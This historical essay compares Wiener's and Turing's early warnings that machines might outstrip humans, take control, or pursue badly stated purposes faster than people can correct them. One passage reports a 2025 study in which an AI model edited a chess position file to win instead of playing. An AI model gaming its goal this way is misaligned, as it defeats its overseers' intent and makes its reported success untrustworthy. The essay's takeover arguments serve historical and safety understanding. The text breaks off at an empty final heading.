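# Norbert Wiener and Alan Turing: two early warnings about thinking machines

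## The meeting of 1947 and what each man brought to it

Norbert Wiener (1894–1964) was an American mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Alan Turing (1912–1954) was a British mathematician whose work became the foundation of computer science. They met in England in 1947, when most electronic computers were still plans on paper. Within a few years, both had warned the public about thinking machines. Turing said in about 1951 that they would outstrip human powers and eventually take control. Wiener warned from 1947 until his death that machines would carry out badly stated purposes faster than people could correct them. Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence now often mention the two together. There is little evidence of what passed between them, and nearly all of it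 comes from Wiener.

### Wiener: prediction and feedback

Wiener came to the subject through gunnery. He explained in *Cybernetics* (Wiener, 1948) that by early in the Second World War, aeroplanes flew at an appreciable fraction of the speed of the shells fired at them. A gunner therefore had to aim at where the plane would be when the shell arrived, and somebody had to predict that position.

The simplest way to predict a plane's position is to extend its present course in a straight line. This works badly once the first shell has burst and the pilot begins to dodge. But he cannot dodge freely, because too sharp a turn would make him faint or break up the aircraft, the controls take time to act, and a man under fire tends to fall back on the habits of his training. Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow therefore treated the flight path as a time series, a run of measurements whose past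 gives statistical information about its future. Let x(t) be the plane's position at time t, and h the time the shell needs to reach it. The predictor uses only the values of x up to time t to form an estimate x̂(t + h). The best predictor minimizes the average of the squared error, [x(t + h) − x̂(t + h)]². Given the statistics of the flight paths, the calculus of variations yields an explicit solution, and Wiener and Bigelow could build apparatus to implement it. But Wiener reported that the conditions of anti-aircraft fire did not justify special equipment for predicting curved flight, though the government used the mathematics to smooth data.

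Both the gunner and the pilot were parts of the system he was trying to describe, so he needed a theory that covered people as well as machinery. He and Bigelow found it in what engineers call feedback. A controller compares the result of an action with the intended result and uses the difference to correct the next movement. A ship's steering engine works this way, and so does a person picking up a pencil, who could not name the muscles involved but continually reduces the distance left to reach it. If the correction is too abrupt or comes too late, the rudder overshoots, the next correction overshoots further the other way, and the mechanism swings wildly until it breaks down. Wiener and Bigelow asked the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth whether any patients behaved like that. He immediately answered that injury to the cerebellum often produces such a condition, called purpose tremor. The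 three men published a paper together in 1943.

Wiener's idea of a learning machine, one whose way of choosing what to do changes with its experience, grew out of the same work. In the preface he added to *Cybernetics* in 1961, he called the idea as old as cybernetics, because a predictor could gather its own statistics on past flights and adjust itself to them. His clearest example was a more recent checkers program by Arthur Samuel of IBM, which scored each possible move by a weighted sum of such things as the number of pieces and their mobility. Wiener pointed out that such a program is a learning machine only when it goes back over games won and lost and resets the weights. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat the man who had programmed it. Turing had raised the possibility of machines that learn in a London lecture in February 1947, a few months before Wiener's visit.

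### Turing: the universal machine

Turing started from a question in logic. The German mathematician David Hilbert had asked whether some definite method could decide, for any mathematical statement, whether it is provable. Proving that no such method existed required first defining what a method is. Turing's 1936 paper defined one using an imaginary machine. The machine has a paper tape divided into squares and a head that reads the symbol on one square, erases it or prints another, and moves left or right. A finite table specifies what the machine does in each situation. Turing's biographer, Andrew Hodges, writes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing* that such a table corresponds to what we would now call a computer program.

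With an elaborate enough table of instructions, a machine can read the table of any other calculating machine and do what that machine would have done. Such a machine is called a universal machine, and it needs only a new program, not new machinery, to do a new task.

In the same paper, Turing proved that no machine can tell, for every table, whether a machine following it would print an endless decimal. If one could, it would be possible to list all the machines that do so, and then build a new machine whose first digit differs from the first machine's first digit, whose second differs from the second machine's second, and so on. The new machine would also print an endless decimal, so it would have to be on the list, yet its decimal would differ from every one listed. From this result, Turing showed that Hilbert's method cannot exist either.

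These results reached Wiener's circle before Turing himself did. In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the young logician Walter Pitts published a theory of networks of idealised nerve cells, each of which either fires or does not. McCulloch recalled that he had been on the wrong track until he saw Turing's paper, and that he and Pitts were then "treating the brain as a Turing machine" (Husbands and Holland, 2012, *Warren McCulloch and the British Cyberneticians*). Pitts moved to MIT in the autumn of 1943 to work with Wiener, who noticed that a nerve cell's all-or-nothing discharge matches the choice between 0 and 1 in a binary digit.

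Turing spent the war at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, where he became the chief scientific figure in the attack on the German Enigma cipher and saw the most advanced electronics of the day. Afterwards the National Physical Laboratory at Teddington, near London, commissioned him to plan an electronic computer. According to Hodges, Turing's ideas led the field in 1946, but few people recognised it. The American projects had stronger backing, and Turing could not mention his wartime work.

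Wiener had also proposed a computer. In 1940 he sent Vannevar Bush, the engineer who had led MIT's work on computing machines, a memorandum recommending electronic tubes instead of gears, binary arithmetic, a fast erasable memory, and a sequence of operations that would run from start to finish without human intervention. The proposal did not have enough priority at the time for anyone to begin work on it. By 1947, then, Wiener and Turing had in common logic, which Wiener had studied under Bertrand Russell, and electronics, and both thought that computing machines and brains might help explain each other.

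### Three weeks in England

Wiener described his trip to England twice, first in the introduction to *Cybernetics*, which he signed in Mexico City in November 1947. In the spring of that year he received an invitation to a conference at Nancy, in eastern France, on harmonic analysis, the branch of mathematics that breaks signals into simple waves. On the way there and back he spent three weeks in England, chiefly as the guest of the biologist J. B. S. Haldane. He met most of the people working on fast computing machines, especially at Manchester and Teddington, and was glad of the chance "above all to talk over the fundamental ideas of cybernetics with Mr. Turing". He also visited the psychological laboratory in Cambridge, where Frederic Bartlett's staff were studying the human operator in control systems.

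He says nothing more about the conversation. Ten pages earlier, in a passage on mathematical logic, he ranks Turing as "perhaps first" among those who had explored, purely in thought, what a machine can logically do. He adds that Turing served the British government during the war "as a worker in electronics". This leaves out Turing's work breaking ciphers, probably because Turing was not free to tell people about it.

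The word "cybernetics" is a later label for what they discussed. Wiener wrote that the term went back no further than the summer of 1947 and that he used it for earlier years as a convenience. In his second account, *I Am a Mathematician*, Wiener (1956) remembered choosing it from the Greek for "steersman" after he returned from Europe, while he was in Mexico working on *Cybernetics*, the book a Paris publisher had asked him for on that trip. The introduction to *Cybernetics* is the best guide to the "fundamental ideas", which included feedback, the message as a statistical quantity, and the likeness of nerve cells to switches. Another, which he wrote had long been clear to him, was that a fast computer could act as the central nervous system of an automatic machine, with photoelectric cells or thermometers for senses and motors for limbs.

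Wiener also recalled in the memoir that Turing was combining mathematical logic with electronics, as Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had done in the United States. The memoir is unreliable on dates. It places the Nancy conference in the summer of 1946, but Paumier, in *Laurent Schwartz (1915-2002) et le colloque d'analyse harmonique de Nancy*, shows from the organisers' papers that it ran from 15 to 22 June 1947.

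A letter helps narrow down when Wiener met Turing. On 12 June 1947 Grey Walter, who studied the electrical activity of the brain at Bristol, wrote to the Cambridge physiologist Lord Adrian that "a Professor Wiener, from Boston" had visited the day before; the web page *W. Grey Walter and Norbert Wiener* quotes the passage. That visit was four days before the conference opened. In his memoir, Wiener places it on his return journey, qualified by "I think", which cannot be right unless he went to Bristol twice. He places Teddington on the outward journey. If he remembered that correctly, he talked with Turing in late May or the first half of June 1947. But since he seems to have misplaced the Bristol visit, they may have talked after the conference.

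Historians have no transcript of the talk and no exact day for it. Nothing in either of Wiener's accounts suggests that the two men discussed the dangers of machines. Wiener did write a few pages later that the social possibilities of automatic machines, "for good and for evil", had occurred to him long before the public knew of the atomic bomb. The subject was therefore on his mind in 1947, but this is not evidence that he raised it at Teddington.

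### How the British saw Wiener

Wiener found interest in his subject as great and as well informed in England as at home, though he thought the Americans had done more to unify it. The British had reasons to see the matter differently. Several of them had arrived at similar ideas on their own, through wartime work on radar and gun control and through Kenneth Craik, a Cambridge psychologist who argued in 1943 that the mind is a kind of machine that builds small models of reality in order to predict events. Craik died in a traffic accident in 1945. Walter told Adrian that Wiener's group was thinking along Craik's lines, "but with much less sparkle and humour". (He and Wiener later became good friends.)

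In 1949 the neurologist John Bates founded a London dining club meant, according to Husbands and Holland in *The Ratio Club*, for those "who had Wiener's ideas before Wiener's book appeared". Turing joined just after the first meeting. The club also invited Wiener, who intended to come at least once, but travel difficulties and poor health seem to have prevented him, so he and Turing did not meet again there.

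The fullest comparison of the two men is in Hodges's biography, *Alan Turing: The Enigma* (1983). Hodges writes that Wiener regarded Turing as a cybernetician, and the word came close to describing Turing's interests, which fitted no existing academic subject. But Hodges sees in Wiener an "empire-building tendency" that turned almost every field of human effort into a branch of cybernetics. He also finds Wiener completely humourless, whereas Turing expressed solid ideas lightly. And he thinks Wiener was too quick to believe reports of progress. His example is the claim in *Cybernetics* that McCulloch and Pitts had explained how the brain recognises visual patterns. That theory began when an anatomist saw McCulloch's diagram of a reading device for the blind and asked whether it showed a layer of the visual cortex.

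In one story then going round, experimenters measured the capacity of human memory by hypnotising bricklayers and asking them the shape of a crack in a particular brick of a particular house. The story turned out to be a hoax. Hodges says such cybernetic tales amused Turing. Walter made the same complaint about humour in a letter from the week of the visit, which supports Hodges's portrait of Wiener despite Hodges's evident sympathy for Turing. The press ranked the two men by fame. When the magazine *News Review* ran a feature on Wiener in February 1949, it included a photograph of Turing, who appeared, in Hodges's phrase, as "a planet round the Wiener sun".

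### Butler's *Erewhon*

When writing about machines and power, both men referred to the English writer Samuel Butler, whose novel *Erewhon* (1872) contains a warning that machines may come to rule mankind. Wiener mentioned Butler, but not the book's title, in the introduction he finished that November, and Turing named *Erewhon* in his talk of about 1951. Butler had first presented the idea in 1863, four years after Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, in "Darwin among the Machines", an article for a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. In the novel, a traveller visits a country that gave up most of its machinery about five hundred years earlier. A scholar there hands him the treatise that led to this, and his translation of it fills three chapters, called "The Book of the Machines".

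The treatise begins with the argument that machines could become conscious later even though they have little consciousness now. An observer of the young, molten earth would have denied that minds could ever arise on it, and yet they did. The writer then points out that living things have taken millions of years to reach their present form, while machines have changed beyond recognition in a few centuries. He fears "the extraordinary rapidity with which they are becoming something very different" rather than any existing machine, and he sees no prospect that human powers will grow at a similar rate.

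He then takes up objections, the most natural being that machines exist only to serve us, since we scrap any that fail to. He replies that "the servant glides by imperceptible approaches into the master". Mankind would die out in six weeks without any tools or mechanical knowledge. Many people already spend their lives feeding and tending engines, and those who decline to adopt the best machines lose out to competitors who do. Human rivalry thus weeds out the worse machines and multiplies the better, as the struggle for existence does with animals, and this can happen without the machines wishing for anything. Another objection is that machines cannot reproduce. He answers that red clover cannot either without the bumblebee, yet nobody concludes that clover has no reproductive system, and people may play the bee's part for machines. A further objection is that an engine has no will, and he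 answers that a man's actions are also the product of the forces that have acted on him.

He concludes that people should destroy the more advanced machines at once, while they still can, even though those machines are harmless in themselves. The Erewhonians fought over this proposal in a civil war that is said to have killed half the population. The opponents of machinery won, using every known improvement in weapons and several new ones, and then wrecked the complicated machines and burned the books on mechanics.

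This is satire, as Butler said, but many reviewers wrongly thought he was ridiculing Darwin. In the preface to the second edition he denied it, professed the deepest admiration for Darwin, and described the machine chapters as an example of "the specious misuse of analogy", aimed at another book that he declined to name. That description fits the bee and the clover well enough, but it fits the passage on dependence less well. That passage doesn't need a likeness between engines and animals, only the observation that people who rely on machines and compete with one another cannot easily give the machines up.

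## Turing's warning: machines that outstrip us and take control

Turing mentions Butler's novel in the last sentence of *Intelligent machinery, a heretical theory* (1951), the short talk in which he predicted that machines would take control. The exact date of the talk is unknown. In *The Essential Turing*, an edition of Turing's main papers, Jack Copeland (2004) says Turing gave it on *The '51 Society*, a discussion programme that the BBC produced in Manchester. He cites a 2001 interview with Peter Hilton, a mathematician who was a regular on the panel. The archive at King's College, Cambridge, lists the text as a lecture to the '51 Society and dates it only to about 1951. In the chapter *Broadcasts and Intelligent Machinery* (2012) of her biography of Turing, his mother Sara wrote that his first broadcast was a different talk, on 15 May 1951. If she and Copeland are both right, the heretical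 talk was broadcast after that date.

### A machine with a schoolmaster

Turing's heresy was to deny the commonplace "You cannot make a machine to think for you." He first dealt with an objection from logic. A theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel, or Turing's own result of 1936, shows that any machine built to settle mathematical questions will fail to answer some that a mathematician could answer. Turing replied that mathematicians' ability to find new methods comes with sometimes being wrong. A machine that was also free to make mistakes might find new methods too, but it would have to learn from its mistakes, since repeating the same one would soon make it recognizable as a machine.

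He then sketched how such a machine might work. It has no hands or feet and communicates by typewriter, so it would spend most of its time on games such as chess, Go and perhaps bridge. Its memory is a chronological list of every statement made to it or by it, and every move and card it has played. "Indexes of experiences" make the list usable. One index might record when each word had occurred, and another the patterns of stones that had come up on parts of a Go board.

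When the machine has to choose, it looks up features of the present situation in its indexes to find what it did in similar situations and how well that turned out. Turing thought a crude rule, such as going with the majority, would do at first. Under that rule, if the machine had made the same move in five similar positions, with good results in three and bad results in two, it would make the move again. Later it might study its own past choices and work out a better rule.

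For this to work, some results have to count as good. Turing gave the schoolmaster two keys, one for pleasure and one for pain. In a 1948 report he had explained that pleasure tends to fix the machine's present way of behaving, while pain breaks it up so that random variation can produce another. He expected that the machine would in time seek whatever had regularly gone with pleasure, and that it would find some signs of anger so ominous that the schoolmaster would no longer need to "apply the cane".

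Each machine also has a tape of random 0s and 1s to use in its choices, so that its experiences do not completely determine its behaviour. Turing thought the tape would be useful in experiments, because a teacher could steer a machine through ten good choices by setting ten of the digits by hand. An unaided machine would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of making the same ten choices, so at least one machine in about a thousand should develop as far as the one that had help.

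Turing also worried that a builder could cheat by arranging the lessons so that the machine grew into a form he had planned in advance. Turing thought this almost as bad as hiding a man inside. To test a builder's honesty, he proposed a schoolmaster who knew nothing of the machine's inner workings and a mechanic who could repair it or restore it to an earlier state, but could not teach it. This was far beyond anything Turing could build. In January 1952 he said that he had tried to teach a machine a simple operation, and that it learned so slowly that he had to intervene a great deal.

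### From intellect to control

The warning itself takes up one paragraph at the end of the talk. Turing asks his audience to assume, for the sake of argument, that such machines are possible, and to look at the consequences. The argument runs as follows:

1. Thinking machines of this kind are a genuine possibility.
2. Once machine thinking has started, it will probably not take long "to outstrip our feeble powers".
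3. The machines will not die.
4. They will be able to converse with each other and so sharpen their wits.
5. At some stage, therefore, we should expect them "to take control", as in *Erewhon*.

Steps 3 and 4 support step 2. People spend twenty years or more on their education, and much of what they learn is lost when they die, whereas a machine would keep its learning and could share it. This is a good reason to expect machines to keep improving after people have stopped, but a weaker reason to expect them to improve quickly, and Turing had no working example to judge the speed by.

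Step 5 does not follow from the others. They show at most that machines would think better than people, and Turing gives no reason why the better thinker should end up in charge. Clever people often work for less clever ones. The machine he describes cannot move, and it depends on a schoolmaster who can cause it pain and a mechanic who can undo its education. Since it learns by seeking pleasure, it might well come to want control of its pleasure and pain keys, but Turing does not draw that conclusion.

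Butler's argument from dependence and competition would fill the gap in Turing's argument, and Turing may have cited *Erewhon* for that purpose. If so, the machines' intelligence matters mainly because it makes them more useful, and their immortality and conversations with each other add little to the case.

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) hints at another reason to think that machines that outstrip us would take control. He writes that we like to think man is necessarily superior to the rest of creation, because then there is no danger of his "losing his commanding position". The assumption seems to be that we command the other animals because we are cleverer, so anything cleverer than us would command us. But this generalises from a single case, and Turing was describing a common feeling without arguing that it was sound.

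### The BBC talk of 15 May 1951

The other talk, *Can digital computers think?* (1951), was one of five that computer pioneers gave on the BBC's Third Programme that spring. *Brains, Tortoises, and Octopuses* (Allan Jones, 2016), a study of BBC talks on machine intelligence, describes how two earlier speakers reassured listeners. The mathematician Douglas Hartree told them that a computer carries out instructions "literally and blindly and without thinking". Max Newman, Turing's colleague at Manchester, made a similar point a week before Turing spoke.

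Hartree relied on Ada Lovelace, who had written in 1843 about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. "It can do whatever we know how to order it to perform," she wrote. Turing agreed that this described how people used computers in 1951, with a mathematician planning every step of a calculation. Her sentence can also be read as saying that a machine can do *only* what we know how to order it to do, which he thought was false. A working machine does only what we order, but we may not know what our orders will lead to. He compared this to planting a seed, which grows whether or not the gardener understands germination. If a programme did something interesting that nobody had anticipated, he would say that the machine had originated it.

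He had been working on this reply since at least his London lecture of February 1947, in which he imagined a machine that could change its own instructions beyond recognition and still do useful calculations. He likened it to a pupil who had learned much from his master and "added much more by his own work". In 1950 he said that machines often took him by surprise. He thought people who denied this assumed that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it.

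Turing's point about surprise is the weaker answer to Lovelace, since he admitted that he was often surprised because he had calculated carelessly. The self-modifying machine is a better answer because its user may not know which instructions it will be following next month. If Turing is right, people who write a machine's programme may still be unable to foresee its behaviour. He saw this as good news, and compared it to a teacher's pleasure when a pupil does something they were not taught.

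Turing's case that a computer could think rested on his universal machine. If the brain is a machine whose behaviour can in principle be calculated, a computer with enough storage and speed can imitate it. Turing acknowledged that this condition was open to doubt, because the physicist Arthur Eddington had argued that quantum mechanics made such a calculation impossible. He also thought that imitating a brain would take a computer at least a hundred times as large as the one at Manchester, and that nobody knew what programme to write. He compared the task to writing a book about family life on Mars while stranded on a desert island without enough paper.

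Turing turned to danger only near the end, when he was explaining why so many people dislike the idea of a thinking machine. Such a machine might be cleverer than people, "and then where should we be?" Even if people could hold machines in check, perhaps by turning off the power "at strategic moments", he thought the species would still feel greatly humbled. He said the pig or the rat might also supersede us one day, but we have lived with both for so long without their getting much cleverer that we no longer worry about it. He thought the danger from machines was much closer and, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within the next millennium. He called it "remote but not astronomically remote" and said it "can give us anxiety".

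In the May talk, Turing leaves open whether switching the machines off would work, and he dwells on the humiliation people would suffer even if it did. He doesn't predict that machines will take control. He does predict this in the heretical talk, but he gives no date and doesn't mention the power switch. Writers often combine the two talks. Diane Proudfoot (2015), in *Mocking AI Panic*, quotes the May talk's line about the next millennium, then adds "And then, he said," and quotes the heretical talk's line about taking control. Her readers could easily conclude, wrongly, that Turing expected machines to be in charge within a thousand years.

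### Earlier versions of the thought, 1947 to 1950

Turing's first public remarks on the subject concerned jobs. In the February 1947 lecture, to the London Mathematical Society, he divided the people who would work with his planned computer into masters, who would write its instructions, and servants, who would feed it with cards and repair it. The computer would in time take over from both, with mechanical limbs and sense organs replacing the servants. It could replace the masters because once any technique becomes routine, someone can write instructions for the machine to do it. But the masters might refuse to let this happen, and protect their work with mystery and excuses "couched in well chosen gibberish". Turing called this "a very real danger", and it was the first danger he named in this connection.

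In the same lecture he warned that a computer interprets whatever it is told without any sense of humour or proportion. Unless people tell it exactly what they mean, he said, "trouble is bound to result". He was talking about the exact languages that programmers would need, and he did not develop the point further.

By 1948 Turing was writing about mankind as a whole. His report for the National Physical Laboratory begins with the reasons people assume that machines cannot be intelligent. The first is that they are unwilling to admit that mankind could have rivals in intellectual power. He wrote that intellectuals feel this as much as anyone and "have more to lose". He was already comparing this prospect to that of another animal species superseding us, which he thought almost as disagreeable. He dismissed the objection as purely emotional, but allowed that those who feel its force are "bound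 to be left feeling rather uneasy about the whole project".

In the 1950 paper this became the "heads in the sand" objection, that the consequences of machines thinking would be too dreadful, so we should hope that they cannot. Turing thought the objection called for consolation more than refutation, and suggested looking for consolation in the transmigration of souls. His dismissal is logically fair, because an outcome can be dreadful and still happen. But he did not argue that the consequences would be harmless.

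### His dates

Turing made several forecasts, not all about the same achievement. In the imitation game, now called the Turing test, an interrogator questions a person and a machine by typed messages and tries to tell which is which. In 1950 Turing wrote that in about fifty years computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ would play it so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of being right after five minutes. In May 1951 he thought it probable that by the end of the century it would be "extremely difficult" to tell a machine's typed answers from a man's.

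Eight months later he sounded more cautious. In *Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?* (1952), a BBC discussion broadcast that January, Newman suggested that a machine would need a long time before it stood any chance "with no questions barred". "Oh yes, at least 100 years, I should say," Turing answered. He may have lost some confidence or, as Copeland thinks, he may have had a harder contest in mind. Copeland's reading fits the 1950 forecast, which required the machine to fool people only three times in ten, but it fits less well with Turing's 1951 phrase "extremely difficult".

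In Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen's *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), people chatted for five minutes with a human and a program at once. They picked GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model instructed to adopt a persona, as the human 73% of the time. That rate is far higher than Turing forecast in 1950, though it came about 25 years later than he expected. It also came well before 2052, the earliest date implied by his 1952 estimate for a machine to stand a chance with no questions barred, although five minutes is a short time for such a contest.

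Turing's date for machines surpassing us, within the next millennium, is much looser. If a machine could pass for a person by 2000, or even by 2052, and would soon outstrip us after that, as he said in the heretical talk, it should need far less than a thousand years. He probably meant the millennium as an outer limit, to contrast with the several million years a pig might need to surpass us.

### Whether he meant it

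No recording of Turing's voice survives (The Aperiodical, *I’ve re-recorded Alan Turing’s “Can Computers Think?” radio broadcasts*, 2018), so readers have to judge his tone from the scripts, and they have reached quite different conclusions.

Copeland called the vision of machines taking control "now hackneyed" and added, "No doubt this is comic-strip stuff." In his next sentence, though, he credited Turing with a profound grasp of what the universal machine could become, at a time when the few existing computers were tiny. Copeland was judging how the image looked in 2004, after decades of films and novels had made it a cliché, so his remark is not evidence that Turing was joking.

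Proudfoot thinks Turing was joking, at least in part. In her view, he answered the panic about machines with "gentle mockery" that had "a serious edge", and seemed almost to welcome the lesson in humility. His mention of the transmigration of souls and his solemn comparison with pigs both support her reading. But the comparison does not make the fear look silly, because Turing uses it to explain why we are right not to worry about pigs and then says that machines are different.

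Bernardo Gonçalves, who has written several papers on Turing, reads the remarks as satire, meaning irony with a point. He thinks their target is intellectuals who guard their power, and that Turing looked forward to machines that would do their work and turn them into ordinary people. Unlike the other readings, this one explains why intellectuals appear so often in these passages. They are the masters with their gibberish in 1947, they have more to lose in 1948, and they value the power of thinking most highly in 1950. In the heretical talk they fear for their jobs and oppose the machines, and Turing teases them that they will have plenty to do trying to understand what the machines are saying.

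This reading fits less well where Turing speaks of everyone. In the May talk "we, as a species" are humbled, and in the heretical talk the feeble powers are "ours". Gonçalves also suggests that Turing hoped learning machines, brought up by individuals instead of companies or states, would spread power more evenly. The main support is a joke Newman remembered, in which proud owners repeat the funny things their machines said that morning. This is weak evidence, and such a hope is hard to reconcile with a talk that ends with the machines in control.

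Turing was ironic about people who feared thinking machines, but this does not show that he thought there was nothing to fear. He seems to have believed that machines could rival or surpass us. He raised the possibility in a report to his employers, in a philosophy journal and on the radio, and gave reasons for it in the heretical talk. There is much less support for the claim that machines would take control, which rests on one sentence and a reference to a satirical novel. He did not ask anyone to stop work on thinking machines, and he closed the May talk by saying that the attempt to make one would help us greatly in finding out how we think ourselves.

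## Wiener's warning: machines that pursue what we asked for, not what we want

Wiener gave his first warning in the last pages of the introduction to *Cybernetics*, which he finished a few months after his trip to England. He thought engineers could already build automatic machines of almost any complexity, and that factories without workers would come as soon as people put into them the kind of effort they had put into wartime radar. He wrote that this made the dominance of machines, as Samuel Butler had imagined it, an immediate and "non-metaphorical" problem.

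The problem Wiener described was economic. Automatic machines do the work of slaves, and anyone who competes with slave labour has to accept its conditions. The first industrial revolution had devalued the human arm, since no labourer with a pick and shovel could live on a wage low enough to compete with a steam shovel. Wiener expected the second to devalue the brain, "at least in its simpler and more routine decisions". Skilled scientists and administrators might survive it, as some skilled carpenters had survived the first, but people of average ability or less would have nothing to sell that anyone would pay for. This could happen even if machines never learned or disobeyed, as long as employers found them cheaper than people.

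Wiener did not think anyone could stop this. If scientists suppressed their work, they would only leave the field to "the most irresponsible and most venal of our engineers". He wanted a society based on values other than buying and selling, and he took his concerns to the labour unions. One or two senior people in the Congress of Industrial Organizations, an American union federation, gave him a sympathetic hearing. But they agreed with him that union officials, whose training was in wages and workshop disputes, were unprepared for questions about the existence of labour itself.

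He also refused to do war work. After Hiroshima, according to a review-essay in *The New York Review of Books*, he decided to have nothing to do with government or industry and to spend much of his time educating the public. When a researcher working on guided missiles at an aircraft company asked for a copy of one of his wartime papers, Wiener refused, saying that such missiles could only "kill foreign civilians indiscriminately". He admitted that this was a token protest, because the researcher could get the paper from the government. The *Atlantic Monthly* printed his reply in January 1947, and it also appears in the 1989 edition of *The Human Use of Human Beings* (Wiener, 1950).

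In *Cybernetics*, Wiener advised his colleagues to keep to fields remote from war and exploitation, such as physiology, and to make sure a large public understood what was coming. Some people hoped the new science would improve our understanding of society enough to outweigh its contribution to the concentration of power. He believed that power always collects in the hands of the most unscrupulous, and called this "a very slight hope".

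### Machines that learn

In 1949 Wiener wrote an essay for The New York Times, *The Machine Age* (Wiener, 1949), but the newspaper did not print it and it lay at MIT for six decades. In the passages that Vice quotes, he still feared an industrial revolution of "unmitigated cruelty" and added another danger. If people build machines that learn from experience, every degree of independence they give a machine is "a degree of possible defiance of our wishes". The genie will not willingly go back into the bottle, he wrote, and we have no reason to expect it to be well disposed to us. But a genie has a will of its own, and learning from experience does not obviously give a machine one.

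*The Human Use of Human Beings*, published the following year, was a popular version of *Cybernetics* without the mathematics. In the 1954 revised edition, Wiener used chess to explain how a learning machine could go wrong without ill will. A designer can build in a rule as a constraint, which the machine can never alter, or as a preference, which the machine may change with experience. Unless the rules of chess are constraints, a learning chess machine may turn "without notice" into a machine that does something else.

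Something close to this happened in 2025. In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*, Bondarenko and colleagues at Palisade Research told AI models to win against a strong chess program and gave them access to the computer it ran on. In some runs, OpenAI's o1-preview edited the file that recorded the position to give itself a winning one. This met the stated goal, though the instruction implied winning by playing chess.

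In December 1948, a Dominican friar, Père Dubarle, reviewed *Cybernetics* in *Le Monde* and imagined a *machine à gouverner*, a governing machine that would gather information about markets and opinion and work out the state's best decisions. Wiener answered that the real danger was some people using such a machine to increase their control over everyone else. He thought the machine was still far too crude to take control of humanity by itself. He also complained that Americans had plenty of know-how but too little "know-what", meaning the ability to decide what their purposes should be.

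Wiener was calmer still in a 1952 paper. Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, quotes him as writing that the dangers of the machine were those of "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings", not of an independent will. The quoted phrase describes his later argument better than the image of the genie does.

### Understanding that comes too late

Wiener developed that argument in a lecture in Chicago in December 1959, which the journal *Science* published on 6 May 1960 as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). He completely rejected the common belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it. Many people inferred from this belief that they could always step in and change what a machine was doing, so they dismissed Butler's prediction.

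His evidence was the checkers program by Arthur Samuel of IBM, which had learned to beat its author. Wiener overstated the case when he concluded that such machines escape from the "completely effective control" of the people who make them. He reported in his 1964 book *God and Golem, Inc.* that Samuel was no expert at checkers and could beat the program again after a little instruction and practice. Losing at checkers also didn't mean losing control of the program, since Samuel could have stopped or rewritten it whenever he liked. The program did show that Samuel could not foresee all its moves, because if he could have, as Wiener pointed out, he would have won easily.

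A machine that surprises its makers becomes dangerous when it also acts too fast for them to correct it. Wiener allowed that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they build. But they may not understand it until long after it has finished its task, when their criticism is useless, just as a driver who reacts too slowly hits the wall before stopping the car. On this account, people may be unable to correct a machine that is no more intelligent than they are if it works faster than they can follow.

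Wiener explained this in terms of feedback. To correct an action, a person needs the power to change it and information that it needs changing. Patients with locomotor ataxia may have healthy muscles, but they cannot stand up because they do not get signals from their muscles and tendons about the position of their bodies. People who can turn a machine off but lack timely information are in a similar condition, because they "may not know, until too late, when to turn it off".

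His example was a bottle factory with a program for maximum productivity. The owner may go bankrupt from the stock of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Suppose, to put illustrative numbers on it, that the factory makes 10,000 bottles a day and the owner sells 6,000. The stock grows by 4,000 a day, and after 180 days he has

(10,000 − 6,000) × 180 = 720,000 unsold bottles.

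If he had counted them after a week, he would have found only 28,000. If the factory made 100,000 a day and sales stayed the same, it would pile up 720,000 unsold bottles in less than eight days. A faster machine gives the owner less time to discover the same mistake. In both cases the factory works properly and does exactly what he asked.

### The purpose put into the machine

Wiener's most serious example was nuclear war. He thought it quite likely that learning machines would one day help to decide when to launch a nuclear attack. The machines would have to learn from war games, because enough real nuclear wars to learn from would probably wipe out humanity first. Somebody would have to define victory in those games. If the rules awarded points for enemy bases destroyed, for example, and deducted none for the player's own cities, a machine might learn a strategy that scored highly but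 let the player's own country be destroyed. Wiener called this "a nominal victory on points" that sacrificed everything we care about, including national survival. The checkers program did not have this problem, because the rules of checkers define what counts as winning.

He used "The Monkey's Paw", a horror story by the English writer W. W. Jacobs, to explain what these cases have in common. A sergeant-major back from India shows an old couple a dried paw that grants its owner three wishes. The father wishes for £200. Soon afterwards a man comes from the factory where their son works to tell them that he has died in the machinery. The company, without admitting responsibility, offers them £200 as consolation. They wish for their son back, and that night his ghost knocks at the door. They use the third wish to send it away.

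In *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener explained that magic of this kind grants what people ask for, "not what you should have asked for". The father wanted £200, but he also wanted his son to stay alive, which nobody wishing for money would think to add. People can therefore state a purpose sincerely and still state it badly, because they leave out conditions they take for granted.

Wiener told two other stories alongside this one. In one, a sorcerer's apprentice sets a broom to fetch water and does not know the words that will stop it. In the other, from the *Arabian Nights*, a genie has vowed to kill the fisherman who frees him. Wiener presented all three as tales of literal-minded magic, but the genie means to do harm. His story therefore belongs with the fear of hostile machines that Wiener had expressed in 1949, rather than with the 1960 argument that the broom and the paw illustrate.

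His conclusion applies to machines that people cannot effectively interfere with once started, because the action is too fast and irrevocable. Wiener wrote that anyone using such a machine must be certain that "the purpose put into the machine" is what people actually want, and not "a colorful imitation" of it. The danger depends on both the wrong purpose and the failure to intervene. The owner of the bottle factory would have had no stockpile if he had asked for only as many bottles as he could sell, however rarely he looked. He could also have asked for as many bottles as possible and come to little harm, provided he looked every week.

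Wiener also compared the machine to a slave. Masters want slaves to be obedient and intelligent enough to help them, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He imagined a clever Greek philosopher who came to control the actions of the less intelligent Roman who owned him. He thought that as machines worked at higher levels, the catastrophe of machine dominance that Butler foresaw came nearer.

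This argument is weaker than the one about the bottle factory, because a slave has wishes of his own and good reason to resent his master. Wiener could have made the point without relying on those wishes or that resentment. An intelligent helper is useful partly because it finds methods its master would not have thought of, so the master cannot forbid those methods in advance.

### Samuel's refutation

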